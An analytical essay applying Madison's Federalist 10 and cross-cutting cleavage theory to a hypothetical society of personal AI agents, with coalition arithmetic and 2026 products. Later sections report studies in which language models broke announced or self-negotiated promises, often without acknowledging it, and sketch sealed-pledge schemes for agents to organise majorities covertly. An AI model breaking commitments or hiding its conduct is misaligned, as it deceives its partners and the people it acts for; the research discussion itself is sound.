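# Madison on Faction and Cross-Cutting Cleavages in a Society of AI Agents

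## Madison's argument, cross-cutting cleavages and personal AI agents

James Madison argued in *The Federalist 10* (1787) that a large republic protects its citizens from an oppressive majority better than a small one does. A large country contains many different interests, so a majority seldom wants the same unjust thing. When one does, its members are scattered over a wide territory and have trouble finding each other and acting together. Sociologists and political scientists later added that people who oppose each other on one question are often allies on another, which gives each side some reason not to push the other too far.

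These ideas date from a time when finding allies took letters, meetings and travel. In the autumn of 2026, Meta and OpenAI began offering the public AI agents that act for a single person, sending emails and negotiating bills. If everyone had such an agent, and the agents could find each other and make deals in seconds, the difficulty of finding allies might disappear, and with it part of the protection that Madison described, though that difficulty may never have protected much.

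### The argument of Federalist No. 10

The essay appeared in a New York newspaper on 22 November 1787, in a series signed "Publius" that urged the state to ratify the proposed Constitution. Madison begins with a complaint he thinks is partly fair, that American governments too often let a self-interested majority decide questions with little regard for justice or the rights of the minority. He wants to solve this problem while keeping majority rule.

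Madison defines a faction as a group of citizens, whether a minority or a majority, united by a common passion or interest that is opposed to the rights of other citizens or the lasting interests of the whole community. A group can therefore be large, organized or selfish without being a faction. Farmers who ask for a road are an interest group, but Madison would call them a faction if they used their votes to cancel their debts. His examples of "improper or wicked" projects include the abolition of debts, paper money and the equal division of property, though many later readers would reject at least one of these examples. Identifying a faction requires a judgment about rights and the common good, so an alliance of AI agents is not a faction merely because of its size.

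Madison gives two ways to deal with factions, and the first is to remove their causes. A government could do this by destroying liberty, which he calls worse than faction itself. Liberty feeds faction as air feeds fire, but nobody would abolish air to prevent fires. A government could also try to give all citizens the same opinions, passions and interests. He thinks this is impossible because people reason imperfectly and will reach different opinions when they are free to think for themselves. Self-love ties those opinions to their passions, so they hold them strongly. People also differ in their abilities, and where government protects the use of those abilities, they acquire different amounts and kinds of property. Their property then shapes what they want from the law.

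Madison considers unequal property the most common and durable source of faction. It sets owners against people without property and creditors against debtors, and it splits owners into landed, manufacturing, mercantile and monied interests. But people can also fight without a material cause. Where they have no serious reason to quarrel, "the most frivolous and fanciful distinctions" have been enough to start violent conflicts.

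Madison does not expect legislators to be impartial either. No one may judge their own cause, yet creditors and debtors do so when they legislate on private debts, and landowners and manufacturers do so when they legislate on tariffs. Taxes tempt a majority most of all, because it saves every shilling that it shifts onto the minority. Enlightened statesmen, who might settle these matters fairly, will not always be in charge, and even they would have to weigh remote consequences against somebody's immediate gain.

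That leaves the second way, controlling the effects of faction. A minority faction is easier to control because the majority can vote it down. It may obstruct the government and disturb the peace, but it cannot turn its scheme into law. Madison gives this argument one sentence, and it is probably the least supported step in the essay, since it assumes that the majority notices the scheme and cares enough to vote on it. A majority faction is more dangerous because majority rule allows it to plunder its neighbors lawfully. Madison thinks conscience and religion will not stop it either, because they restrain individuals poorly and lose force as more people act together.

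A pure democracy, by which Madison means a small society whose citizens assemble and govern in person, has no remedy for faction. A majority will nearly always come to share a common passion, and the assembly lets them communicate and act together. A republic differs in that citizens elect representatives and the country can be much larger.

Madison argues that wiser representatives may refine public opinion, but he concedes that schemers may also win office and then betray the voters. He thinks large republics choose better representatives. A legislature needs enough members to guard against the plots of a few, but few enough to avoid the confusion of a crowd, so its size does not grow in proportion to the population. A large republic therefore has more suitable candidates for each seat, and a dishonest candidate must deceive more voters. He adds that a representative with too many constituents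 will know too little about their circumstances. Still, he rests his argument mainly on the size of the country and the number of its people.

### The two obstacles in a majority's way

A larger territory hinders an oppressive majority in two ways. First, it includes a greater variety of parties and interests, so a majority of the whole is less likely to share a motive for invading the rights of others.

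Suppose a country has ten equal districts. In three of them, 70 percent of voters want to cancel all debts, and in the other seven, 30 percent do. If each district governed itself, three would cancel debts. In the country as a whole, only 42 percent support the plan, so it fails. Enlarging the country helps only because opinion differs from place to place. If 60 percent of voters in every district wanted to cancel debts, joining the districts would change nothing.

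The second obstacle concerns ability. Even if a majority shares an oppressive motive, Madison writes, its members will find it harder in a large country "to discover their own strength" and to act together. A debtor in Georgia in 1787 knew what he wanted but had little idea how many people in Massachusetts agreed with him, and people who don't know they are a majority will not act as one. If they did find out, they would still have to settle on a plan, agree on how to divide the gains, and keep everyone to the bargain until the vote.

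Madison adds that when people know their purpose is unjust or dishonorable, distrust checks communication between them in proportion to the number whose agreement they need. To illustrate with numbers that are not in the essay, suppose each person the plotters approach has a one-in-a-hundred chance of exposing them. If they approach ten people, the plot stays secret about nine times out of ten. With a hundred people it stays secret a little more than one time in three, and with a thousand almost never.

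Bad roads and slow mail hold back every large group, including one with a just cause, while distrust mainly holds back people with something to hide. A technology could remove the obstacle of distance but leave distrust in place, or even increase it. Agents that keep a full record of their dealings make plotting riskier, but agents that can sound out strangers without naming the people they work for make it safer.

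Either obstacle is enough to protect the minority, because oppression requires a motive and an opportunity that, in Madison's word, "coincide." Losing one obstacle therefore does not by itself lead to oppression. But the minority is then protected only by the other, so the loss matters more if that one is weak.

Personal AI agents affect the two obstacles very differently. They directly reduce the second, because finding people with a similar aim, sounding them out, working out terms and checking that everyone keeps them are tasks of communication and record-keeping, which software does easily. In its ability to act together, a continent of people with such agents would come to resemble the small assembly in which Madison thought faction had no cure.

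Agents affect the first obstacle less directly. A creditor with an agent is still a creditor, and if agents faithfully do what people want, the country keeps the same variety of wants and the same causes of faction, which Madison traced to human nature and property. Two complications, though, make the obstacles somewhat harder to separate in practice than in the essay. First, agents can assemble a package of measures that gives something to each of several groups, and the package may win a majority although no single measure in it would. The members then have a common interest in the package without having shared any motive beforehand. Second, agents might change what people want over time, or give the customers of one supplier something new in common.

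### Cross-cutting and reinforcing cleavages

In this essay, Madison focuses on the number of interests and pays little attention to how they overlap. But a hundred distinct groups could line up in the same two camps on every question, and a country's variety would then protect nobody. The idea of cross-cutting cleavages, divisions that make some opponents on one question allies on another, fills this gap in his argument.

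A cleavage is a lasting division in a society along lines such as class, religion, region or language. In a 1967 essay, the political sociologists Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced the parties of Western Europe to four cleavages: the center against outlying regions, church against state, farming against industry, and owners against workers. They found that the party systems of the 1960s still largely followed lines of conflict from a century earlier.

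Two cleavages cross-cut when opponents on one are often on the same side of the other, and they reinforce each other when the same people are opponents on both. The idea goes back to the German sociologist Georg Simmel, whose *Soziologie* (1908) described how a modern individual belongs to many social circles at once, each with different members.

For example, two societies of a hundred voters might each have 60 workers and 40 owners, and also 60 Catholics and 40 Protestants. A census that counted class and religion separately would give the same results for both.

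| Group | Cross-cutting society | Reinforcing society |
|---|---:|---:|
| Catholic workers | 36 | 60 |
| Protestant workers | 24 | 0 |
| Catholic owners | 24 | 0 |
| Protestant owners | 16 | 40 |

Suppose that both societies vote on two measures, a tax on owners and public funding for Catholic schools, and that everyone votes by class on the tax and by religion on the funding. Both measures pass in both societies, 60 to 40. In the reinforcing society, the same 40 people lose both votes and have little reason to expect anything better from the next one.

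In the cross-cutting society, the Protestant workers and Catholic owners, 48 people in all, win one vote and lose the other. They are under cross-pressure, meaning that their memberships pull them towards opposing sides. The Catholic workers win both votes, but there are only 36 of them, so they need the Protestant workers to pass the tax and the Catholic owners to pass the school money. On each question they depend on people they defeat on the other. Friendships and marriages may matter as much as votes, since a Catholic worker who thinks of owners as the enemy will probably meet some of them at church.

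Crossing cleavages shrink the group that loses everything, but the 16 Protestant owners still lose both votes. A third cleavage, splitting the voters 60 to 40 independently of the other two, would reduce that group to about six people. This is a form of Madison's case for variety, with the added condition that the new divisions must not follow the old ones.

The 16 might also avoid losing both votes. Together with the Protestant workers and the Catholic owners, they form a majority of 64. If the Protestant workers care more about the schools than the tax, and the Catholic owners care more about the tax than the schools, the three groups can agree to vote down both measures, and each will be better off than if both had passed. Political scientists call this kind of trade logrolling. Somebody has to find out what each group cares about most, propose the deal, and persuade people who disagree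 on both questions to keep it. A few energetic people could do this in a society of a hundred, but in a society of a hundred million it has been the job of parties and professional politicians. Personal agents might take over this kind of work.

How far the cleavages of real societies cross-cut is something that researchers can measure.

### Personal agents in late 2026

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person, its principal, in markets, negotiations or politics. The products on sale in December 2026 act in markets and handle some negotiations, but do little in politics.

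Meta released Muse in the United States in September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that runs on its own computer in the cloud, opens a browser, fills in forms, negotiates for its user and keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta's examples include selling a car for more and lowering a bill. Muse asks the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and shows everything it has done and plans to do. A second AI agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. Most of what people need from Muse is free. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half. This is only about one resident in forty, though the growth is very fast for a new product.

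OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe as "always-on agents." The user gives a dot a goal, connects it to apps, and decides what it may do without asking. With the right permissions, a dot can browse the web, send emails and buy things. Individuals at first needed a $100 plan. The *Fortune* reporter Emily Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on 2 December OpenAI opened dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month and extended them to the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI, which had called the service "compute-heavy," attributed the wider release to more efficient models. One of the newer models does the harder everyday tasks for about a seventh of what OpenAI's flagship model of a few months earlier cost. The startup Instinct sells a similar assistant.

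The everyday uses in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are modest. A dot detects that an internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal, or finds that a television bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the owner approves. It also watches for apartments within a budget. Nearly all of these uses involve one person dealing with a company. The closest example to collective action is a dot that finds a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts.

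Neither company's announcement describes a way for an agent to look up other people's agents and form a group with them. Both agents can email strangers, so two people's agents could bargain by email today, though slowly and with their owners' permission. They lack a convenient place to meet and a way to hold each other to a deal. Two restrictions limit contact between agents but don't prevent them from bargaining by email. Meta contains each Muse so that nobody else's agent can reach the computer it runs on, which is a defense against intruders. OpenAI lets a dot exchange text messages only with its owner, but this limit applies only to texting.

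### The scenario and its assumptions

The scenario that tests Madison's argument goes well beyond these products. In it, every citizen has a loyal personal agent, meaning one that pursues what that citizen wants and serves nobody else. Each agent can contact any other and ally with it, with almost no effort or expense. The agents can also make binding agreements, which no party can profitably break because something prevents or punishes a breach. Citizens still cast the votes, and the constitution is unchanged.

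Agents already act for individuals, work around the clock, write to strangers and negotiate over prices, and they are getting cheaper. The assumption that everyone has one is still false but no longer far-fetched, given how fast Muse has spread and how quickly the price of dots has fallen. Even if everyone had an agent, some people could easily have much better ones. OpenAI, for example, sells tiers from $100 to $500 a month above the basic subscription, with larger usage allowances and, at the top, a faster service for some kinds of work.

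The largest assumption is that agents are loyal to their users. In *Your agent, whose interests?*, the technology writer Azeem Azhar (2026) pointed to a possible conflict of interests in Muse. If such an assistant works, it stands between its user and everything the user buys, while a company with its own interests runs it. Meta's promise that Muse does not share conversations with its advertising systems addresses part of this concern, but it does not settle whose interest prevails when an agent chooses among sellers or political allies.

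An honest agent can also fail by misunderstanding the person it works for. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organization that wants agents to represent citizens in public decisions, treats this as an unsolved problem. Its example is a law to phase out gasoline-powered vehicles. Choosing an electric car may come down to price and battery range, and an agent can learn a person's preferences about those. A position on the law also involves household costs, air quality and fairness to other people, and a small error about what matters most to the person can lead the agent to the wrong position. The agent must also know when to stop and ask, and it must resist manipulation.

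CIP has designed tests that give a language model a demographic profile and compare its predictions with real survey answers from thousands of people in 70 countries. These tests are a sensible start, but they measure how well a model predicts the views of groups. A model could accurately predict what most retired farmers think of the law and still misjudge the views of the retired farmer it works for.

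Agents' freedom to form alliances is also mostly an assumption. It depends on the permissions users grant and the limits suppliers build in, and a government could add more limits. Binding agreements are much rarer in politics than in ordinary commerce, where courts enforce contracts. Courts do not enforce bargains over votes, and a secret ballot makes it hard to verify that a citizen voted as promised. Agents could perhaps bind their principals in other ways, such as by holding deposits that anyone who breaks the agreement would lose, but the scenario assumes such devices, and current products do not provide them.

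Granting all these assumptions for now helps identify the source of the danger, even though real agents fall short of them. If the old protections survive in a world of loyal, equal and freely bargaining agents, the danger comes from those shortcomings. If the protections fail even there, making agents more loyal will not restore them.

### Four answers

People who accept the scenario can still disagree about what follows from it, and there are four main positions.

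- The pluralist view is that interests overlap so much that today's winners will need today's losers on some later question, so alliances keep shifting, however cheap they are to form, and no one loses permanently.
- The view that cheap coordination removes Madison's safeguard is that the difficulty of organizing did much of the protecting, and that agents which abolish it will let a dominant coalition find its members, agree on terms and hold on to power.
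- The view that cheap coordination lets agents bargain for everyone is that threatened minorities gain the same powers of search and negotiation as majorities do, and can use them to reach settlements that leave all sides better off than oppression would.
- The view that constitutional rules matter more than the mix of interests, which draws on Madison's own *Federalist No. 51*, is that rights, vetoes and divided powers determine what a majority can do to other people, whether or not its members find it easy to combine.

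## The pluralist view: overlapping interests leave no one losing permanently

Pluralists think Madison's first obstacle, the variety of what people want, is enough protection. An agent can find everyone who shares its owner's aim, but it cannot increase their number. In the country of ten districts where 42 percent of voters wanted to cancel all debts, agents could introduce all those voters to each other in an afternoon, and the plan would still fail because most voters want something else.

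The debtors might still win by supporting another group's measure in return for its votes. Pluralists accept that such majorities will form but doubt that they will last, because the members agree on little beyond the deal.

### Overlapping groups and temporary majorities

In *The Governmental Process*, the political scientist David Truman (1951) described American politics as the work of groups whose members share an attitude and make claims on other groups because of it. He gave two reasons why no group gets everything it asks for. First, memberships overlap. A union member may also be a parent, a taxpayer and a Baptist, so union leaders who press their demands at the expense of schools or churches will divide their own members. Second, many interests are unorganized only because nobody has threatened them yet. Truman called the people who share such an interest a potential group, and thought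 politicians often leave them alone for fear of provoking them into organizing.

That fear was probably too weak in 1951 to support Truman's argument, since organizing a scattered public took years and much money. Agents would strengthen it by making coordination faster and less expensive, which would reinforce one of the mechanisms pluralists rely on. If a bill threatened two million tenants, their agents could notice it and put the tenants in touch with each other before a committee had voted.

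Lipset (1959), studying the conditions under which democracies survive, argued in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* that people with ties to several sides have an interest in keeping political conflict mild. Parties have a similar interest. *Cross-Cutting Cleavages and Social Conflict* gives the example of a socialist party with both Protestant and Catholic voters, which cannot take an extreme position on religion without driving some of them away. This moderating effect requires only that politicians want to win elections, and it would work just as well if the voters' agents talked to each other constantly.

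Robert Dahl (1956), in *A Preface to Democratic Theory*, went further and doubted that majorities rule in any strong sense. He argued that elections and party competition force leaders to consider the wishes of many minorities, but seldom produce one majority that agrees across issues. The winning side is usually a temporary collection of minorities. A tyrannical majority would have to stay together from one issue to the next, and Dahl did not expect this in a diverse society.

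### Why unstable decisions may steady a democracy

In *Pluralism and Social Choice*, Nicholas Miller (1983) pointed out that pluralists and social choice theorists were using the word "stable" in nearly incompatible ways. Pluralists call a political system stable when people who lose a vote accept the result and keep to the rules. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, call a decision stable when no majority prefers an alternative. Miller argued that the patterns of opinion that pluralists praise are essentially the ones that make decisions unstable, and that this instability may help hold the political system together.

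The instability comes from majority cycles, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. In a cycle, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. This can happen even when each voter's preferences are consistent, because different people make up each majority.

In the cross-cutting society of a hundred voters, majority preferences over the tax and the school money form a cycle if the Protestant workers and Catholic owners would each give up the measure they like to stop the one they dislike. "Neither" then beats "both" by 64 to 36. "Both" beats "the tax alone" by 60 to 40, because they differ only in the school money. "The tax alone" beats "neither" by 60 to 40. Whatever the society decides, some majority would prefer something else. The reinforcing society has no cycle, because the same 60 people prefer "both" to every other option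 and the other 40 can offer nothing that would divide them.

The cycle gives the 16 Protestant owners, who lose whenever the society votes on the two measures separately, a realistic chance of getting exactly what they want if they can find the right partners. That chance gives them a reason to keep organizing and voting instead of giving up on the system. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, explains how this differs from the older pluralist argument. Earlier pluralists told someone who lost on the environment that they might win on taxes. Miller added that they might still win on the environment, because the majority that beat them could split.

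Overlapping interests also spread satisfaction more evenly, whether or not there are cycles. Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, scored voters by the share of issues on which the majority agrees with them. In both societies of a hundred the average score is 60 percent. But in the reinforcing society everyone scores either 100 or zero, so the typical distance from the average is 48 points, compared with about 29 in the cross-cutting society. Adding issues makes satisfaction more even still, if opinions on them are independent. With ten issues, each splitting the voters 60 to 40, only about one person in ten thousand loses on all ten, although about one in six still loses on more than half. Miller conceded that an equal share of satisfaction probably steadies a democracy only if the share is reasonably large.

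### Why a cycle leaves no permanent winners or losers

Miller formalized the hopeful part of this argument. If a majority vote is held between every pair of options on any list of possible decisions, a permanent winner is a voter who is on the winning side every time, and a permanent loser is one who is on the losing side every time. Assuming that the number of voters is odd and that nobody is indifferent between two options rules out ties.

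If there is a permanent winner, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. If Ann is that winner, she prefers whatever the majority prefers between any two options, so the majority's ranking matches hers. Her preferences are consistent, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. The majority must therefore prefer A to C too, whereas a cycle would require it to prefer C to A.

A permanent loser, Bob, also rules out a cycle. The majority disagrees with Bob about every pair, so its ranking is the reverse of his. A consistent ranking stays consistent when reversed, so the majority cannot cycle. So if there is a cycle, there is no Ann or Bob, and everybody wins some votes and loses others.

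A society without a cycle may also have no permanent winners or losers. Miller shows this with three voters and four options, which could be sites for a hospital. Each voter wants the hospital in their own town and ranks a central site second. The first and second voters put the third voter's town last, and the third prefers the second voter's town to the first's. The central site beats each town by two votes to one, and the majority ranks the towns consistently, so there is no cycle. Yet each voter loses when the central site beats their own town and wins when it beats either of the others. This helps the pluralists, because an acceptable compromise can spare people permanent defeat without decisions that keep changing.

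### Three citizens divide 100 units

Cycles are hardest to avoid when voters are dividing money. Suppose three citizens, A, B and C, must divide 100 units by majority vote. Each wants as much as possible, and nobody can commit to a deal in advance. A and B first agree to take 50 each.

| Proposal | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A and B share the money | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C makes A a better offer | 60 | 0 | 40 |
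| B makes C a better offer | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| A makes B a better offer | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| C makes A a better offer | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Each proposal beats the one above it by two votes to one. The last is the same as the second, so the cycle can repeat forever. The citizen who is left out can always make a winning offer. The other two share 100 units, so at least one of them has 50 or less. The excluded citizen can offer that person one unit more and still keep at least 49 instead of nothing.

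An equal division does no better, since any two of the three could drop the other and take 50 each. No division is safe. Any two citizens acting together can take all 100 units, so a safe division would have to give every pair at least 100. The totals for the three pairs would then add up to at least 300. That sum counts each citizen twice, so the three shares would have to come to at least 150, but there are only 100 units to divide. In game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no group able to act together could improve on for all its members, and here it is empty.

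All of this depends on A being free to abandon B when C offers more. A binding agreement between A and B would end the bidding at the first line of the table. Without one, any citizen can still gain or lose, and each receives a third of the money on average over the three divisions that keep repeating. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, shows that in larger groups too, whenever one division of a fixed sum beats another, a third division completes a cycle.

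In larger groups, the size of the winning side can also vary more. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker argued that when one side's gain is the other side's loss, and the members can divide the gains as they like, people will form coalitions just large enough to win. This is his size principle, and a coalition of that size is called a minimal winning coalition. Suppose a hundred citizens are dividing 100 units, and 51 votes are enough to decide who gets them. A coalition of 60 gives its members about 1.7 units each. If 51 of them drop the other nine, they get almost two each.

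Riker acknowledged that leaders who are unsure of their support will recruit extra members as insurance. Agents that could report exactly who had joined a coalition would reduce the need for those extra members, so easier coordination might well produce smaller majorities and more losers.

But a bare majority is also easy to break. The 49 people left out need only two defectors. They can offer each defector 4 units, about double what that person has now, and still keep nearly 1.9 units apiece. In 1787 the difficult part would have been finding the two members most willing to switch and getting 49 people to agree on the offer. Agents could do both in seconds. A pluralist can therefore welcome them, because they help the losers break up a majority faster even though they also help it form faster.

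Votes have fixed dates, however, and the bidding has to stop when the ballot closes. If agents make offers until the last second, the winning deal may simply be whichever one was in place when time ran out. If all agents were equally quick, this would spread the losses fairly evenly over many votes, but someone with a slow agent would be left out more often than the arithmetic implies.

### How much protection this gives

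Cycles may be too rare to protect many people. Miller reports that if many voters ranked their options at random, no option would beat all the others in about 9 percent of cases with three options, half of cases with 11, and 85 percent with 50. But real opinions are not random, and cycles mostly disappear when voters broadly agree on which options lie to the left and which to the right, and prefer those nearer their own position. Researchers have found few clear examples in real elections. Mackie examined every serious published case of cycling and considers almost all of the claims mistaken.

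Mackie also argues that pluralists face a dilemma. If cycles allow any minority to go from losing to winning on the same issue, they allow any outcome at all, including extreme ones that most people hate. Citizens would resent this far more than they would enjoy their occasional victories. If outcomes instead stay near the center of opinion, an extreme minority never gets what it wants and only joins a winning side now and then. Suppose that five voters' favorite policies lie like the dots on the five face of a die. The voter in the middle can form a majority with any two of the others, which makes six possible coalitions. All six would choose the middle voter's policy, so a voter in the corner is sometimes in the majority but doesn't change the policy.

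Miller answers that voters who look ahead will confine the cycling to a moderate range of outcomes, which he calls the uncovered set. One option covers another if it beats that option and also beats everything that option beats, which leaves little reason to settle for the covered one. Evidence from William Bianco and colleagues, whose work Mackie describes, supports Miller on this point. They found that about 93 percent of the outcomes in a range of earlier voting experiments fell within the uncovered set. But if outcomes stay in that range, much of the original promise is lost, because people far from the center have little prospect of winning on the issues that matter most to them.

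Mackie's dilemma seems right for questions on which opinion has a center, such as the level of a tax. It is less damaging where people divide money, because a fixed sum has no center and the uncovered set includes nearly every possible division. The losers can then hope for a complete reversal. If agents spent their time bargaining over who gets what, politics would look more like the example of three citizens dividing 100 units, and Miller's argument would apply to more of it.

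Such reversals have a price, though. People cannot plan around a pension or a school budget that may vanish at the next vote, and they will spend effort on bidding that they could have spent on something useful. Where there is a cycle, the order of voting can also decide the result. In the 1950s Representative Adam Clayton Powell repeatedly tried to add a ban on racial discrimination to bills that gave federal money to the states. On aid to schools, Congress had three blocs, none of them a majority:

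| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | aid with the ban | aid without it | no aid |
| Southern Democrats | aid without the ban | no aid | aid with it |
| Republicans | no aid | aid with the ban | aid without it |

In 1956 the House added the ban to the school aid bill and then rejected the bill, so the schools got nothing, although most members would have accepted the original bill. One majority preferred aid with the ban to aid without it, another preferred no aid to aid with the ban, and a third preferred aid without the ban to no aid. This is Riker's best-known example of a cycle, and it depends on his reading of what the members wanted.

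Pluralists can reply that the older benefits of overlapping interests do not require cycles. Mackie notes that recessions, scandals and failed policies also turn majorities out of office, and cross-cutting loyalties would still moderate what people demand. The reply is sound, but it means the losers depend on such events to regain power, whereas Miller argued that they could win again even if nobody's opinion changed.

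The definition of a permanent loser has a deeper weakness, because a group can escape it by winning a single vote on a minor issue. Suppose a society has three groups of 30 people and one group of 10, and the 90 agree to seize the small group's land. They disagree only about how to share it, and their proposals run in a circle like those in the table of offers. The 10 like some of their neighbors better than others, and their preferences do not run in a circle, so they cannot lose all three votes on who gets the land. They win at least one and therefore are not permanent losers by Miller's definition, even though they lose their land under every proposal.

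Miller himself thought the definition of a permanent winner "not very significant politically," because a voter can lose some votes between options that nobody will adopt and still get the final result they want. Similarly, a loser can win some of these votes and still not get the result they want. Counting wins and losses doesn't show which decisions the society finally adopts or how much is at stake in them, and these are what matter to a minority.

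Pluralists answer that the 10 can propose that two of the larger groups take the third's land instead, which would give those two more to share. That proposal has 70 votes. The 10 are in lasting danger only if the larger groups are willing to take land from them but never from each other, perhaps because the larger groups share a religion or a race that the 10 do not. Such a society has a reinforcing cleavage, and pluralists never claimed that it was safe. The 10's protection therefore depends on society having no such cleavage, which may not be true, and easy bargaining does nothing to remove one.

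Even where this move works, it only changes who the victim is. Madison's complaint was that majorities invade the rights of others, and a majority that changes every year can still do that every year. Some losses are also impossible to reverse. In the table of offers, C gets back into the bidding only because C still has a vote to sell. A temporary majority can take that vote away, and may then become permanent. Southern states took the vote from most of their Black citizens in the decades around 1900, and for more than half a century afterwards politicians there could usually win without them.

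Pluralists reply that people who expect to be victims in turn will want to stop the robbery altogether. In *The Logic of Democracy*, McGann defends cycling as a virtue of majority rule. On this view, a party left out of government can offer one of the governing parties very generous terms in return for the one thing it cannot do without. Governing parties that know this have good reason to protect everyone's vital interests, including their opponents'. Some legislatures that divide money do settle on sharing it with nearly all members, and Mackie suggests that a concern for fairness may be part of the reason.

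The three citizens could reach the same result. Taking turns gives each of them a third of the money on average, while an equal division gives them a third every time, without the risk or the bother. But any two of them can still gain today by breaking the equal division, so it lasts only if they care enough about future rounds. An agent instructed to get the most out of the next vote would break it, while one that considered its owner's whole future might keep it if it expected the other agents to do the same.

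## The view that cheap coordination removes Madison's safeguard

The bidding among the three citizens never ends because none of them can make a promise that lasts. People who think that easy coordination removes Madison's safeguard see a similar difficulty in large republics. They argue that oppressive majorities have been rare mainly because a majority is hard to assemble and keep together, and that the variety of interests mattered less than pluralists suppose. If they are right, capable agents would remove most of the protection by making coordination easier, even if everyone still wanted exactly what they want today.

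An essay in the journal *Starting Points* argues that Madison wanted a country large enough to make communication and organization as hard as possible, because a faction needs both to act and he refused to ban either. This is probably half right, since *Federalist 10* also relies on the variety of interests, and *Federalist 51* restates the argument with more emphasis on variety than on distance. But variety is a weak protection against a package deal. If 90 people can agree to seize the land of the other 10, the difficulty of organizing may be the only thing stopping them.

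To carry out such a plan, the 90 have to find each other, trust each other, and keep their agreement until they have the land. Agents would change all three tasks, some more than others.

### Finding allies

The worry about fast communication is older than personal agents. In *After Federalist No. 10*, the political scientist Greg Weiner (2017) observed that Madison's papers, many of them letters, fill more than 30 published volumes, so people in his day could share political plans over long distances, but only slowly. In *The Ultimate Justice of the People*, Weiner calls this slowness the "missing link" in Madison's argument. Madison feared impulsive majorities and believed that a persistent majority always gets its way in the end, yet he was confident that impulsive majorities would not rule the United States. These beliefs are consistent only if passions fade before the people who share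 them can find each other and act. Social media remove the delay, and Weiner adds that they also keep passions alive by feeding them constantly.

Delay can cool passion, but Madison thought the most durable factions come from property. A farmer who wants his debts canceled in March will still want that in September. Slow mail hindered debtors only because it made it hard for them to find each other, and modern technology has already removed most of that difficulty. Liberty Fund, a foundation that publishes classic political texts, asks whether majority factions now form too easily, since they no longer have to spend time and energy overcoming the distances of a large territory.

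The evidence from thirty years of email and social media is mixed. American majorities have not used the internet to push through whatever they like, so finding allies quickly does not seem to be enough to make a majority effective. Weiner points out that in 1789 the Senate confirmed six Supreme Court justices in two days, probably without the public noticing. In 2018, people formed opinions on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination within moments, but his confirmation took three months. Weiner suspects that constant public pressure makes politicians harden their positions before they have had a chance to compromise.

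The internet mostly helps people find others who have already publicly expressed the same views. An agent could search much further, because it would know what its owner might accept, including things the owner has never posted. It could also look for a proposal that people with different aims would all support. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) models this kind of search by treating opinions as points in a space, where a mediator proposes a compromise point. In the simplest version, each agent votes for the proposal if it is closer to the agent's ideal than the position of the agent's current coalition, and a new coalition can form around the proposal. Debtors who want all debts cancelled and debtors who would settle for half could agree on a figure this way without holding a convention.

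### Trusting strangers

Madison expected the risk of exposure to keep plotters quiet, but agents could reduce that risk with sealed pledges. Suppose a measure needs 51 votes to pass. Each willing agent sends a program a pledge to join if at least 50 others do. The program reveals the names only if it collects 51 pledges, and otherwise deletes them. Everyone invited still learns that a plot exists, so the plan may leak, but nobody can name the agents who pledged if the plot fails.

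Sealed pledges don't address the other reason for distrust, which is that partners may break their promises. Language models have a poor record of keeping theirs. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games, including one in which players fish in a lake that collapses if the total catch is too large. The researchers assigned each model a public announcement, showed it what the other players had announced, and then let it choose its real move in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios. Most models usually did not acknowledge in their written reasoning that this broke a promise. But the models had not chosen these promises, and some of the departures hurt nobody.

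A fairer test lets the models negotiate their own promises. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model cross a board of colored squares. Each player could pay for squares of one color and often needed the other's help with the rest, so they promised to cover each other's later moves. Nothing forced them to keep these promises. The six models tested failed to honor 32 percent of them on average, ranging from 1 percent for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for a small Qwen model.

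People often solve this problem by asking about a stranger's reputation. So far, AI agents do this badly, even though they can read a long record in a second. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player does better by cheating. On a scale where zero means that everyone cheats and 100 that everyone cooperates, the models scored 7 with no help. When they met a new partner each round and could see that partner's past moves, they scored only 23 to 32, depending on how much of the history they saw. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

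If agents had to rely on trust, they might be worse at conspiring than Madison's debtors. The case for this view therefore depends on agents being able to enforce their agreements instead of trusting each other.

### Holding everyone to the plan

Tewolde and colleagues also tested enforcement. In one version of their games, the models could sign contracts that based payments between players on what each player did. Every model drafted a contract, the players voted on the drafts, and they played under the winning one if they accepted it. The average score rose to 80. It reached about 70 when players could hand their decisions to a mediator whose plan everybody knew in advance, and 59 when the same players played each other repeatedly.

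The researchers then simulated a population in which the models that earned the most became more common. Cooperation fell even further without any of these devices, but rose to almost 100 percent with contracts, mediators or repeated play. This suggests that better and more self-interested agents would make enforceable bargains more reliable. The newest models in the experiment date from late 2025, and today's are considerably more capable.

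The form of a contract makes a large difference. Wyse and colleagues found that on boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61 percent of the time without a contract and 79 percent of the time when a program carried out the agreed payments automatically. When the contract was in ordinary language and another model interpreted it, the rate was only 46 percent, because the players relied on the contract too much and stopped making the further trades they needed. A political alliance has to deal with questions that nobody foresaw, so its terms would often resemble ordinary language more than a program.

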